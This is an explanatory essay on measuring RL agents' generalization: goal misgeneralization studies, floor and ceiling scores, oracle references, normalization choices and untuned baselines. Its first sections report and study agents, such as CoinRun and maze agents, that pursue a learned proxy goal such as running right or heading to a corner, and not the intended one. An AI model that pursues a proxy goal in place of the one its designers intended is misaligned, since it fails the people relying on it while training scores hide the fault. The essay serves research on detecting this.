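Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun is easy to reduce when designers know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on shifted levels, and that a larger share helped more. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agents pursue coins anywhere in the level.

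It is surprising that 2% is enough, because an agent that only runs right loses little by ignoring the coin. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent misses the coin in about 41% of levels where it has been moved. If only 2% of training levels have a moved coin, these misses lower the agent's training score by 0.02 × 41, or about 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the training score could hardly tell an agent with the right goal from one with the wrong goal.

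In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem based on this observation and then test smaller shares. They call the unintended goal a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. Ordinary CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing, and most levels with a moved coin are distinguishing.

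Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and α ≤ ε, then it can stop at a policy with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on what the network tends to learn, which has to be tested by experiment.

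The experiments use three maze games with a mouse, on grids of 13 by 13 squares:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the maze in distinguishing ones. There were eight training runs of 200 million steps for each setting.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. There were three runs of 200 million steps.
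- In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so that collecting every key wastes time. There were five runs of 400 million steps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing, from 0.001% to 10%. As references, they also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. They tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. With domain randomization, which samples training levels at random from a fixed distribution, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

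The rival training methods choose levels on which the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best achievable. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods should find such levels and train on them more often, and they mostly did. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents with the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method, which also makes small edits to levels, succeeded in all three games at every α above zero when it was given the exact best return for each level. When it estimated the best return from past attempts instead, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, possibly because an agent rarely achieves a high return there by luck, which makes the estimate too low.

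Some of these thresholds depend on how the agent's input represents the game. In Cheese on a Dish, the input has six identical layers showing the dish and one showing the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra layers to encourage the agent to follow the dish. With a single layer for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small values of α. Training time also affects the thresholds. At an α of 0.1%, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but at smaller values of α they still did worse than most of the regret-based methods even after 1.5 billion steps.

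Sorting levels in this way shows which test scores are evidence about the goal. Returns on non-distinguishing levels can show that an agent is capable but not what it pursues, however many such levels the test includes. Sorting also provides a better floor than a script, namely the score of an agent trained with α = 0. This agent has had as much training as the others and can find its way through a maze, but it has had no chance to learn that the cheese matters and the corner doesn't. If another agent scores differently on distinguishing levels, the gap therefore mostly reflects a difference in goal.

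### Scoring the wrong goal directly

A low return on distinguishing levels could mean that the agent is lost rather than pursuing the wrong goal. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored each agent on the proxy goal, for example by giving a point for reaching the corner, but trained no agent on this score. As the true return fell, the proxy return rose, and nearly all agents did well on non-distinguishing levels. The three scores show that the agents could find their way around but were going to the wrong place. The exception was Keys and Chests with α = 1, where the agents had never seen a level with few keys and did badly on such levels.

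A score on the wrong goal needs a floor too, because agents also do the wrong thing by accident. Shah and colleagues provide an example with Monster Gridworld, in which an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters that chase it. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In test episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, which were now useless, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 or 200 steps collected shields at roughly the rate of a random agent once the monsters were gone. Here random play is the right floor, since it shows how many shields an agent picks up just by moving around. (The results average eight runs, after the researchers discarded the best and worst of ten.)

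A return below random play can also indicate a capable agent with the wrong goal. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues used an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following and collecting penalties. It ended far below random play, which would usually earn 0 or 1. Scoring that low took skill, because the agent had to find its way around obstacles to reach the wrong spheres. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Keshari's Miner agents also fell below random play, but probably because they got stuck, so the return alone does not show which kind of failure has occurred.

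Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by making the agent choose between two objects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent followed colour rather than shape, going for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

Brown and Young did this on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in generated mazes, either with one goal throughout or with two goals in sequence. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither. The "neither" count distinguishes failures of ability from preferences.

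The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with their gem and line. The effect varied between particular shapes and colours, so one pair of objects is not enough to establish a general preference. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. Each training sequence produced only one agent, so the patterns across many agents are more reliable than any single agent's preferences.

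### Which floor suits which claim

The right floor depends on what a researcher wants to claim about the agent's behaviour on shifted levels.

| Claim | Floor |
|---|---|
| The agent does better than a trivial rule | A scripted policy on the same shifted levels |
| The agent goes for the coin | The same trained agent with the coin invisible |
| A new training method teaches the intended goal better | An agent with standard training, plus an invisible-coin score for both agents |
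| The agent pursues a particular wrong goal | A random policy's score on that wrong goal |
| The agent prefers one object to another | An equal split between the two objects |

The script used by Armstrong and colleagues is a suitable baseline for the claim that their agents do better than a trivial rule. But the four-fold improvement is a claim about goals, and supporting it would have required scores for both agents with the coin invisible. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard agent still got the coin in 59% of levels when it was invisible, and ACE in 57%. Then almost none of the standard agent's score would come from pursuing the coin, while about 15 points of ACE's would. Each agent needs its own invisible-coin score because agents differ in how long they survive and how much of the level they cross.

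Procgen's floor for CoinRun, the score of an agent that can't see the level, isn't a suitable reference for any of these claims, because a policy that goes right may reach a moved coin more or less often than a coin at the right-hand end.

Making the coin invisible can also mislead, because an agent that has learned to go for the coin has never seen a level without one and may wander or stop when it can't find it. Its invisible-coin score would then be too low, making its pursuit of the coin look stronger than it is. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the agent still reaches the end of the level. They can also choose test levels where the coin is far from the usual route to the right, so that an agent with the wrong goal would rarely touch it and the floor would be close to zero.

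## Oracle and maximum scores, and rescaling between two references

A normalized score is 0 at the floor score and 1 at the ceiling score. A return of 8 is good in CoinRun, where the maximum is 10, but poor in the shooting game StarPilot, where a very good agent scores about 64 in easy mode. To put both games on one scale, researchers need the best achievable return in each, or an estimate of it. They use the words "maximum" and "oracle" for quite different reference scores, some of which an ordinary agent can beat.

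### What can serve as a ceiling

The simplest ceiling is the theoretical maximum, the most points that the rules allow, but agents may be unable to reach it. Procgen's generators don't guarantee that every level is solvable, though Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues believe that more than 99% are, so the best possible average in CoinRun may be slightly below the maximum of 10.

A stricter calculation finds the optimal policy for each level separately and averages max_π R(π, ℓ) over all levels, where R(π, ℓ) is the expected return of policy π on level ℓ. This ceiling allows a different policy for every level, whereas an agent has to play all of them with the same one. Suppose each level has two identical doors, the agent may open only one, and a prize worth 1 point is equally often behind either door. The optimal policy for each level always gets the prize, so the ceiling is 1, but no single policy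 can average more than 0.5.

Regret is the distance from this ceiling. The regret of policy π on level ℓ is

max_π′ R(π′, ℓ) − R(π, ℓ),

which is the return an agent loses by not playing that level optimally. In the game with two doors, even the best agent has an average regret of 0.5. When a normalized score S uses this ceiling, 1 − S equals the average regret divided by (ceiling − floor). A score of 0.7 then means that the agent loses 30% of the range between the floor and optimal play.

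In many games nobody can compute the optimal policy, so researchers use a reference agent instead. This may be a planner, which searches for good actions using facts hidden from the tested agent, or an agent trained on the test distribution, which shows what an algorithm can achieve without distribution shift. The CoinRun agents with unlimited training levels are an example of the second kind. The deeper network did better than the small one, so this kind of reference score depends on the network as well as the game.

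Human play is the usual reference in Atari, where scores are rescaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The human score is a target that agents can exceed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), a reanalysis of published results, reports that two agents scored above 50 on this scale in the game James Bond. World records would be a higher reference, but players set them over many hours, while agents usually get 30 minutes per game, so the paper leaves record-based scores out of its main results.

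### Procgen's three ways of setting the ceiling

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues set R_max, the ceiling in Procgen's normalization formula, in three ways:

- In 11 games, including CoinRun, Maze, Heist and BigFish, they could easily work out the maximum from the rules.
- In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they generated many levels and averaged the highest achievable reward.
- In StarPilot and FruitBot, they trained an agent with PPO for 8 billion steps, using batches eight times the usual size, and took its score.

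Eight billion steps is 40 times the default training length in hard mode and 320 times the default in easy mode. The researchers watched the resulting agents play and judged them to be "very close to optimal". They may well be right, but R_max for these two games is still the score of one trained agent, and a better agent could get a normalized score above 1. Trumpp and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe R_max as the maximum possible score for these games.

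A score of 0.9 therefore means different things in different games. In BigFish, it means that an agent's raw score is 90% of the way from the floor to the score for flawless play. In FruitBot, it means 90% of the way from the floor to the score of a very thoroughly trained network, which may still make mistakes.

The maximum scores also depend on the difficulty mode. StarPilot's maximum is 64 in easy mode and 35 in hard mode. An easy-mode return of 47 gives a normalized score of 0.72 with the easy-mode constants, but 1.36 if someone uses the hard-mode constants by mistake.

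### How much hidden information is worth

A planner with hidden information can set a maximum score that no agent could reach without it. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a game in which they could measure this effect. In each trial, the player has 60 seconds to dip three stones into some of 12 potions and then drop them into a cauldron for points. A stone is worth -3, -1, 1 or 15 points, and potions can change its value. Each potion's effect depends on a hidden "chemistry", which stays the same for the ten trials of an episode and then changes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, so a good player experiments early in the episode and uses the results later.

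Wang and colleagues compared two agents, trained with VMPO and IMPALA, with three hand-programmed reference agents. The oracle has a full description of the chemistry. The ideal observer starts without it, keeps track of which chemistries are still possible, and searches for the actions with the highest expected reward by the end of the trial. The random heuristic dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, then puts it in the cauldron and takes another.

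| Agent | Average score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO (trained) | 156.2 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA (trained) | 140.2 |

The oracle's 4.1-point lead over the ideal observer is what the hidden information is worth. It is part of every agent's regret, and no agent can avoid it by playing better. In Alchemy it is tiny, probably because one trial of experiments usually rules out most chemistries. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead could even be due to chance. (The ideal observer plans only to the end of the current trial, so it is not quite the best possible player over a whole episode, but Wang and colleagues found that planning further ahead brings little benefit.)

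The two ceilings are so close that the choice between them hardly matters. If the random heuristic is the floor, VMPO's normalized score is 0.08 with the ideal observer as the ceiling and 0.07 with the oracle. The choice of floor matters far more, because with a floor of 0 the same agent would score 156.2 / 284.4, or 0.55, and appear to have mastered half the game, although it does little better than dipping stones at random.

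A ceiling is more convincing if a trained agent can get near it. Wang and colleagues also made a version of Alchemy that replaces pictures and movement with lists of symbols. VMPO did no better there, scoring 155.4 points, so difficulty with seeing or moving did not explain its low score. When they added the chemistry to its input in training and testing, its score rose to nearly that of the ideal observer. The agent could use the chemistry when given it but had not learned to work it out by experiment.

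### An oracle that agents can beat

Planners with hidden information can also be too weak to serve as a ceiling. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) describes a puzzle with a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates every cell based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The agent succeeds if it turns all the cells to 0 within 32 steps. Pan trained agents on some of the rules and tested them on 30 others, so the test levels are shifted.

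Pan's oracle is a planner that has the hidden rule. At every step it tries out 512 random sequences of eight actions in simulation, picks the best sequence and carries out its first action. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. The oracle-normalized score of an agent with success rate p is

ON(p) = 100 × p / 0.187.

The best of the seven learned agents in the main comparison succeeded 5.6% of the time under new rules, which gives it a score of 30. Without the oracle, 5.6% would look like almost complete failure, and a reader couldn't tell how much of that was due to the puzzle's difficulty.

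But 512 sequences are a tiny sample of the roughly one trillion (32⁸) possible ones. Pan also tested a hand-written program that is not given the rule. After every step, it updates the probability of each candidate rule, and it chooses actions that bring the row closer to the goal or reveal more about the rule. Although it had less information than the oracle, it chose its actions better and succeeded in 20.15% of episodes under new rules, for a score of 108.

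The oracle fails more clearly in a smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps, where Pan found every rule solvable. Under two of the chaotic rules, the planner succeeded in only 10% and 5% of episodes, though with just 20 episodes per rule. Agents trained on each rule alone succeeded in 95% and 94%. On a scale where the planner gets 100, they would score 950 and 1,880. Pan calls the planner a reference with a fixed budget, not an upper limit, but the word "oracle" still suggests an upper limit.

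Such a reference holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Pan advises estimating the planner's success rate again whenever the mix of rules, the number of steps, the starting rows or the planner's budget changes. In Pan's quick test with one episode for each of the 30 test rules, the planner succeeded twice, a rate of 6.7%. Dividing by 6.7% instead of 18.7% would raise the best learned agent's score from 30 to 84. The two rates are consistent, since the 95% confidence interval for so few episodes runs from about 1% to 22%, but an estimate this imprecise is not usable as a ceiling.

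The oracle score also depends on the mix of rules. Both of the planner's successes came under the eight stable or periodic rules, and it failed under all 22 chaotic ones, so a test set with fewer chaotic rules would probably have a much higher oracle score. When Pan doubled the length of an episode to 64 steps, the best learned agent's success rate fell from 5.6% to 4.8%. Without an oracle score for 64 steps, we can't tell whether skill fell relative to what is feasible. Dividing both rates by 18.7% would suggest that it did, but that oracle score is for the shorter episodes.

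### What a vanishing oracle gap proves

A researcher can also compare an agent with one trained on the test data itself. If both do equally well, the tested agent seems to have learned everything the test could teach it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, applied this idea to language models trained by reinforcement learning. They define the oracle performance gap as

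(oracle's score − agent's score) / oracle's score,

where both scores are for the test questions, the agent trained on the training questions, and the oracle trained on the test questions. The table shows their results for two sets of mathematics questions and two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from their scores, gives the agent's improvement as a share of the oracle's improvement.

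| Questions and model | Before training (%) | Trained on training questions (%) | Trained on test questions (%) | Oracle performance gap (%) | Share of oracle's improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 | 100 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | -0.05 | 101 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 | 81 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 96 |

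The gaps are close to zero, and Chen and colleagues found the same with another training algorithm, another model family and questions from other fields. They conclude that testing such models on unseen questions no longer reveals much about generalization, because models that saw the questions in training do no better.

This conclusion depends on the oracle being strong, and on MATH it is weak. Chen and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what memorization can achieve, but a model that had memorized the test questions would answer nearly all of them correctly. The smaller oracle answers only 64.62% correctly, 2.42 points more than before any training. This may be because the training method samples five answers to each question and rewards the correct ones, so the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. Two models that have barely changed will have nearly the same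 score, whichever questions they trained on.

The formula also uses a floor of 0, although the models could answer most of the questions before training. With the untrained model's score as the floor, the smaller model's gap on GSM8K grows from 1% to 19%, because the agent achieved only 81% of the oracle's improvement. The gap on MATH stays at zero.

A test where training makes a large difference would be better. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, the larger model appears to rise from 52.24% to 75.20% when trained on the training questions and to 75.60% when trained on the test questions, which would be much stronger evidence. But the HeadQA scores listed for the untrained models match, to two decimal places, those listed for models fine-tuned on the test questions by imitating answers, so one of the two pairs of scores may be a copying error.

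Chen and colleagues also trained models to imitate written answers, instead of training them with reward, and found oracle gaps of between 5% and 36%. They take this as the normal pattern. On MATH, however, the larger model's imitation-trained oracle scored 64.20%, while the same model scored 68.80% before training. When training makes both models worse, a large gap between them isn't good evidence that the test is informative.

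The gap seems to return when the questions are sorted by difficulty. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels. On the hardest questions, the larger model trained on them scored 64%, while those trained on easier levels scored 52% to 57%. But the model that scored 64% had seen those questions in training. In a second experiment with new questions, the model trained on the hardest level scored 52.5% on the hardest questions, and the other four scored between 47.5% and 55%. Much of the gap in the first experiment may therefore come from having seen the questions before.

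If the CoinRun agents with unlimited training levels serve as the oracle, a small gap indicates good performance only when the oracle itself performs well. With 500 training levels, the deeper network solved 80.25% of new levels and its oracle solved 98.29%, a gap of 18 percentage points. With 16,000 levels, the gap was 0.5 points. Because this oracle is strong, the small gap means that the agent generalizes almost perfectly to new levels from the same generator. The small network's gap with 16,000 levels was also small, at 2.7 points, but the network failed on 12% of new levels and its oracle failed on 10%.

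A gap near zero shows that, for one network and training method, training on the test data would help little. It doesn't show that the agent has mastered the task, and it doesn't measure performance on shifted levels.

### How rescaling weights the games

Rescaling also affects comparisons between agents, even if neither is close to the floor or the ceiling. If a benchmark averages normalized scores over G games, agent X's lead over agent Y is

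(1/G) × Σ_g (X_g − Y_g) / (c_g − f_g),

where X_g and Y_g are their raw returns in game g, and f_g and c_g are its floor and ceiling. The floor cancels out of the numerator but remains in the denominator. One raw point in game g is worth 1 / (c_g − f_g), so raising a game's floor increases its weight in the average.

Suppose there are two games, both with a ceiling of 10.

| Agent | Return in game 1 | Return in game 2 | Average with floors 0 and 0 | Average with floors 5 and 0 |
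|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Y | 7 | 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.575 |

With both floors at 0, a raw point is worth 0.1 in either game, so Y's 1.5-point lead in game 2 outweighs X's 1-point lead in game 1. With a floor of 5 in game 1, a point there is worth 0.2. X's lead then counts for 0.2 and Y's for 0.15, so X ranks above Y, although their raw scores are the same as before.

X leads if 1 / (10 − f) is greater than 1.5 / 10, which happens when f, the floor of game 1, is above 3.33. This threshold is well within the range of floors that researchers use. If game 1 were CoinRun, using the random policy's score of 3.28 that Keshari measured as the floor would put Y ahead by less than 0.001. Using the blind policy's score of 5 would put X ahead by 0.025.

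The published Procgen constants weight the games unequally in the same way. In hard mode, CoinRun has a floor of 5 and Jumper has a floor of 1, and both have a ceiling of 10. An agent that solves one more level in a hundred gains 0.1 raw points in either game, which raises its normalized score by 0.020 in CoinRun but only 0.011 in Jumper.

There is a good argument for this weighting, but only if the floor measures what the researcher means to exclude. If a blind policy solves half of the CoinRun levels, for example, only the other half can measure what sight adds, so each of those levels should count for more. The weighting also means that an error in one game's floor changes the ranking of agents across the whole benchmark, not just how that game's scores look.

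A wrong ceiling also changes the weights. Within one game, the ratio of two normalized scores, (X − f) / (Y − f), depends only on the floor f, because the ceiling cancels. The ceiling, but not the floor, affects how much of the remaining gap to optimal play an improvement closes. In FruitBot, for example, the ceiling is 32.4, the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps, so improving from 26.2 to 27.9 closes 27% of the gap. If that agent had reached only 30, the same improvement would close 45%.

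### Dividing by PPO's score

Many Procgen papers instead divide each return by that of PPO, which most of the new methods build on. PPO then scores 1 in every game, and a score of 1.5 means 50% more points than PPO. This scale is easy to read, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it produces heavy-tailed scores, so a few very large values dominate the average. They compared six methods on all 16 games, with ten training runs per game.

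The large values come from games where PPO does badly, which makes the divisor small. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) lists test returns for PPO and two methods that extend it, PPG and IDAAC, after 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. The table rescales the returns for seven games in two ways, by dividing by PPO's return and by using Procgen's floors and ceilings.

| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC | PPG / PPO | IDAAC / PPO | PPG, floor and ceiling | IDAAC, floor and ceiling |
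|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.9 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 3.86 | 6.38 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 47.2 | 37.0 | 1.90 | 1.49 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Ninja | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 14.3 | 23.3 | 1.83 | 2.99 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
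| Average | | | | 1.77 | 2.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

When scores are normalized by PPO's, IDAAC's average is 23% higher than PPG's. When they are rescaled between floors and ceilings instead, it is only about 3% higher. Most of the PPO-normalized gap comes from one game, BigFish. Without BigFish, the averages are 1.48 for IDAAC and 1.42 for PPG. Without Plunder as well, PPG leads by 1.34 to 1.18.

This happens because a raw point is weighted by 1 / 2.9 in BigFish and by 1 / 26.2 in FruitBot, about a ninth as much. A perfect BigFish player would score 40 / 2.9, about 14, while an agent that reached the FruitBot ceiling would score 32.4 / 26.2, about 1.24. Rescaling between each game's floor and ceiling gives a point about the same weight in both games (1 / 39 and 1 / 33.9).

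PPO's score is also uncertain. In BigFish, it is 2.9, with a reported spread of 1.1 either way. IDAAC's ratio there is 6.4, but it would be 10.3 if PPO had scored 1.8 and 4.6 if PPO had scored 4.0. An unlucky set of PPO runs in one game can make every other method look much better on the whole benchmark.

Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on where a game's designers put zero. If BigFish gave every player 10 free points per episode, IDAAC's ratio would drop from 18.5 / 2.9 = 6.4 to 28.5 / 12.9 = 2.2, though the agents would play no differently. A score rescaled between a floor and a ceiling would stay the same, because the free points would raise the agent's return, the floor and the ceiling equally. In FruitBot, where random play has a negative return, a poor enough reference agent would reverse the sign of the ratio.

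Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling with Procgen's published lower and upper reference scores instead of dividing by PPO's return, partly because these scores also suit methods unrelated to PPO. Dividing by PPO's return is a reasonable way to show how much a change to PPO improves it in a single game, but averaging the ratios across games causes problems.

### References that nobody has published

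Readers can convert between scales only if they have the reference scores. They don't have them for Gato, a single network trained to imitate recorded play in hundreds of tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports Gato's performance on each task as a percentage, where 0% is a random policy's score and 100% is the expert's. Gato scored above 50% in more than 450 of 604 tasks.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) presents an agent similar to Gato but leaves Gato out of its Procgen comparison. This is because Gato's Procgen results are reported relative to the policy that collected its training data, and as far as the researchers know, that policy's score has not been released.

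The missing number makes a large difference. If G is the percentage as a fraction, F the random policy's return and E the expert's, then the raw return is

R = F + G × (E − F).

Suppose an agent's score in Heist is 60% of the way from the random policy's to the expert's, and that the random policy gets 3.15 on new levels, as Keshari's does. If the expert scores 5, the agent's return is 4.26, and if the expert scores 9, it is 6.66. On Procgen's easy-mode scale, these returns become normalized scores of 0.12 and 0.49. The same 60% could therefore describe an agent that barely beats a blind policy or one that is fairly good.

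An expert's score isn't necessarily a ceiling. Gato did better than the expert on a block-stacking task after further training on 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of it.

A simple remedy is to report the raw scores along with the normalized one. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), a paper on another agent of this kind, does this for each Atari game, listing the random score, the expert score and the agent's raw score. In Atlantis, these are 12,850, 320,680 and 66,980, so the normalized score is (66,980 − 12,850) / (320,680 − 12,850), or 0.18. Readers who prefer human play as the ceiling can recalculate the score. The table also gives the spread of the expert's score, which shows how unreliable the expert ceiling is. In Atlantis, the spread is 418,247, larger than the expert's score itself.

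## What competing methods and ablations show about the cause of a gain

A typical paper on generalization trains agents with a new method A and an older method B, finds that A scores higher on new levels, and concludes that A's new component is what helps. Good floor and ceiling scores don't make this inference safe, because A and B usually differ in other ways too. Roughly,

S(A) − S(B) = component + tuning + size + data and compute + information,

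where S is the test score and each term on the right is the part of A's lead that comes from that difference between the methods. The conclusion follows only if the last four terms are close to zero. Both methods need equally well-chosen settings, networks of equal size, equal amounts of data and compute, and the same information. (Chance differences between training runs come on top of all this.) Published comparisons have gone wrong on each of these points.

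### Untuned rivals

Hyperparameters are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have dozens of them, and values that work well in one game can fail in another.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues compared PPO with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on Procgen. Rainbow learned almost nothing useful with its default settings. The researchers suspected that the variety of levels made the updates too erratic, so they ran eight copies of the training program in parallel and averaged their updates, which improved Rainbow greatly. PPO was still more consistent across the 16 games, but Rainbow did clearly better in several of them. If they had tested only the default settings, readers might have concluded that algorithms like Rainbow don't work on generated levels.

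*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a deliberately flawed comparison to show how a baseline tuned for a different task can mislead. It compares an imagined new algorithm, DeepQ, with a freely available copy of DQN in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. DeepQ looks much better, but DQN's settings came from a different game. Once the researchers retuned them for Lunar Lander, DQN improved so much that the first comparison proved worthless.

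Showing that an old method fails takes more evidence than showing that a new one works, because one good setting is enough to show success, but a failure might always disappear with some other setting. Patterson and colleagues therefore think researchers should spend more time on the older method than on their own. Researchers tend to do the opposite, because they have worked on their own method for months and know it best.

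Researchers should also try the same number of settings for each method, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose every setting of an algorithm has a true average score of 50, and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points. The best of 10 settings will then score about 54.6 on average, and the best of 100 about 57.5. An algorithm tried with 100 settings would appear to beat an identical one tried with 10 by almost 3 points. Retraining the algorithm with the chosen setting and new seeds removes this inflation, though the chosen setting may still not be the best.

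### Ordinary training in image recognition

A well-known study of image recognition shows how much careful tuning of the simplest method can matter. In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on several kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on another kind, such as sketches. Many specialised algorithms are designed to make classifiers robust to this change. The simplest alternative is ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training images combined.

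In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that nobody could fairly compare the results of earlier papers because their data, networks and selection rules differed too much. They built a common benchmark, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods. In the published version, which covers fourteen algorithms, they report that none beat ordinary training by more than one point under the same conditions.

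They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Such a rule needs images to test the settings on, and using images from the test distribution gives away information that would be missing in a new situation. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) treated methods equally by giving each one 20 settings and the same number of training steps, but it chose the settings on images from the test distribution. Even with this help, none of the earlier specialised methods was consistently best across the sets of images.

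Later papers report larger gains, but the size of some gains depends on which baseline figure is used. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 87.3% for the best specialised method, a lead of 3.5 points. But *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists ordinary training at 85.5% on the same images, which would cut the lead to 1.8 points. The best method also uses a network made of several specialised parts, so its lead may come partly from the network.

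*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method beats all its rivals on PACS and two other datasets. In this comparison, most of the network was frozen and the methods could train only the rest. The paper justifies this as a way to hold the network's capacity fixed, which is reasonable. But when every method could train the whole network, the new method scored 95.0% on photographs and ordinary training scored 95.1%. The advantage may therefore exist only when most of the network is frozen. However, this check covers one kind of image and three runs, and the scores were so high that there was little room for a difference.

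*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* proposes a method with one gain too large to attribute to an untuned baseline. The gain is on a set of coloured digits, where colour is a useful clue to the right answer in some domains and misleading in another. When the test reversed the clue, ordinary training scored 21.1%, 13 specialised methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, and the proposed method scored 59.9%. In the two other tests with coloured digits, it did no better than ordinary training. DomainBed therefore leaves open the possibility that specialised methods work, but it shows that small leads over an untuned baseline are not evidence that they do.

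### Random levels against chosen levels

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of ordinary training is domain randomization, which picks levels at random. Competing curriculum methods choose levels based on how the agent is doing. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) stores levels that score high for usefulness and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels.

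Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, compared these methods in grid mazes, in XLand-MiniGrid and in JaxNav, a simulation of robots that find their way with laser range readings. Domain randomization held up well in several tests:

- With four robots navigating at once in JaxNav, neither PLR nor ACCEL beat it.
- With one robot, all methods had similar average success on random levels.
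- In the grid mazes, most methods scored about the same on hand-designed levels, and on mazes with few walls there was hardly any difference at all.

PLR and ACCEL are supposed to pick levels with high regret, but they can only estimate it. Rutherford and colleagues found that these estimates mostly failed to identify levels from which the agent could still learn. In JaxNav, agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts at the stored levels, depending on the version of the method.

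Rutherford and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler rule, Sampling For Learnability (SFL). If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p × (1 − p). This is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. SFL runs the agent on thousands of random levels, then trains it on those with the highest learnability. It beat domain randomization in all the environments, most clearly on each agent's worst levels.

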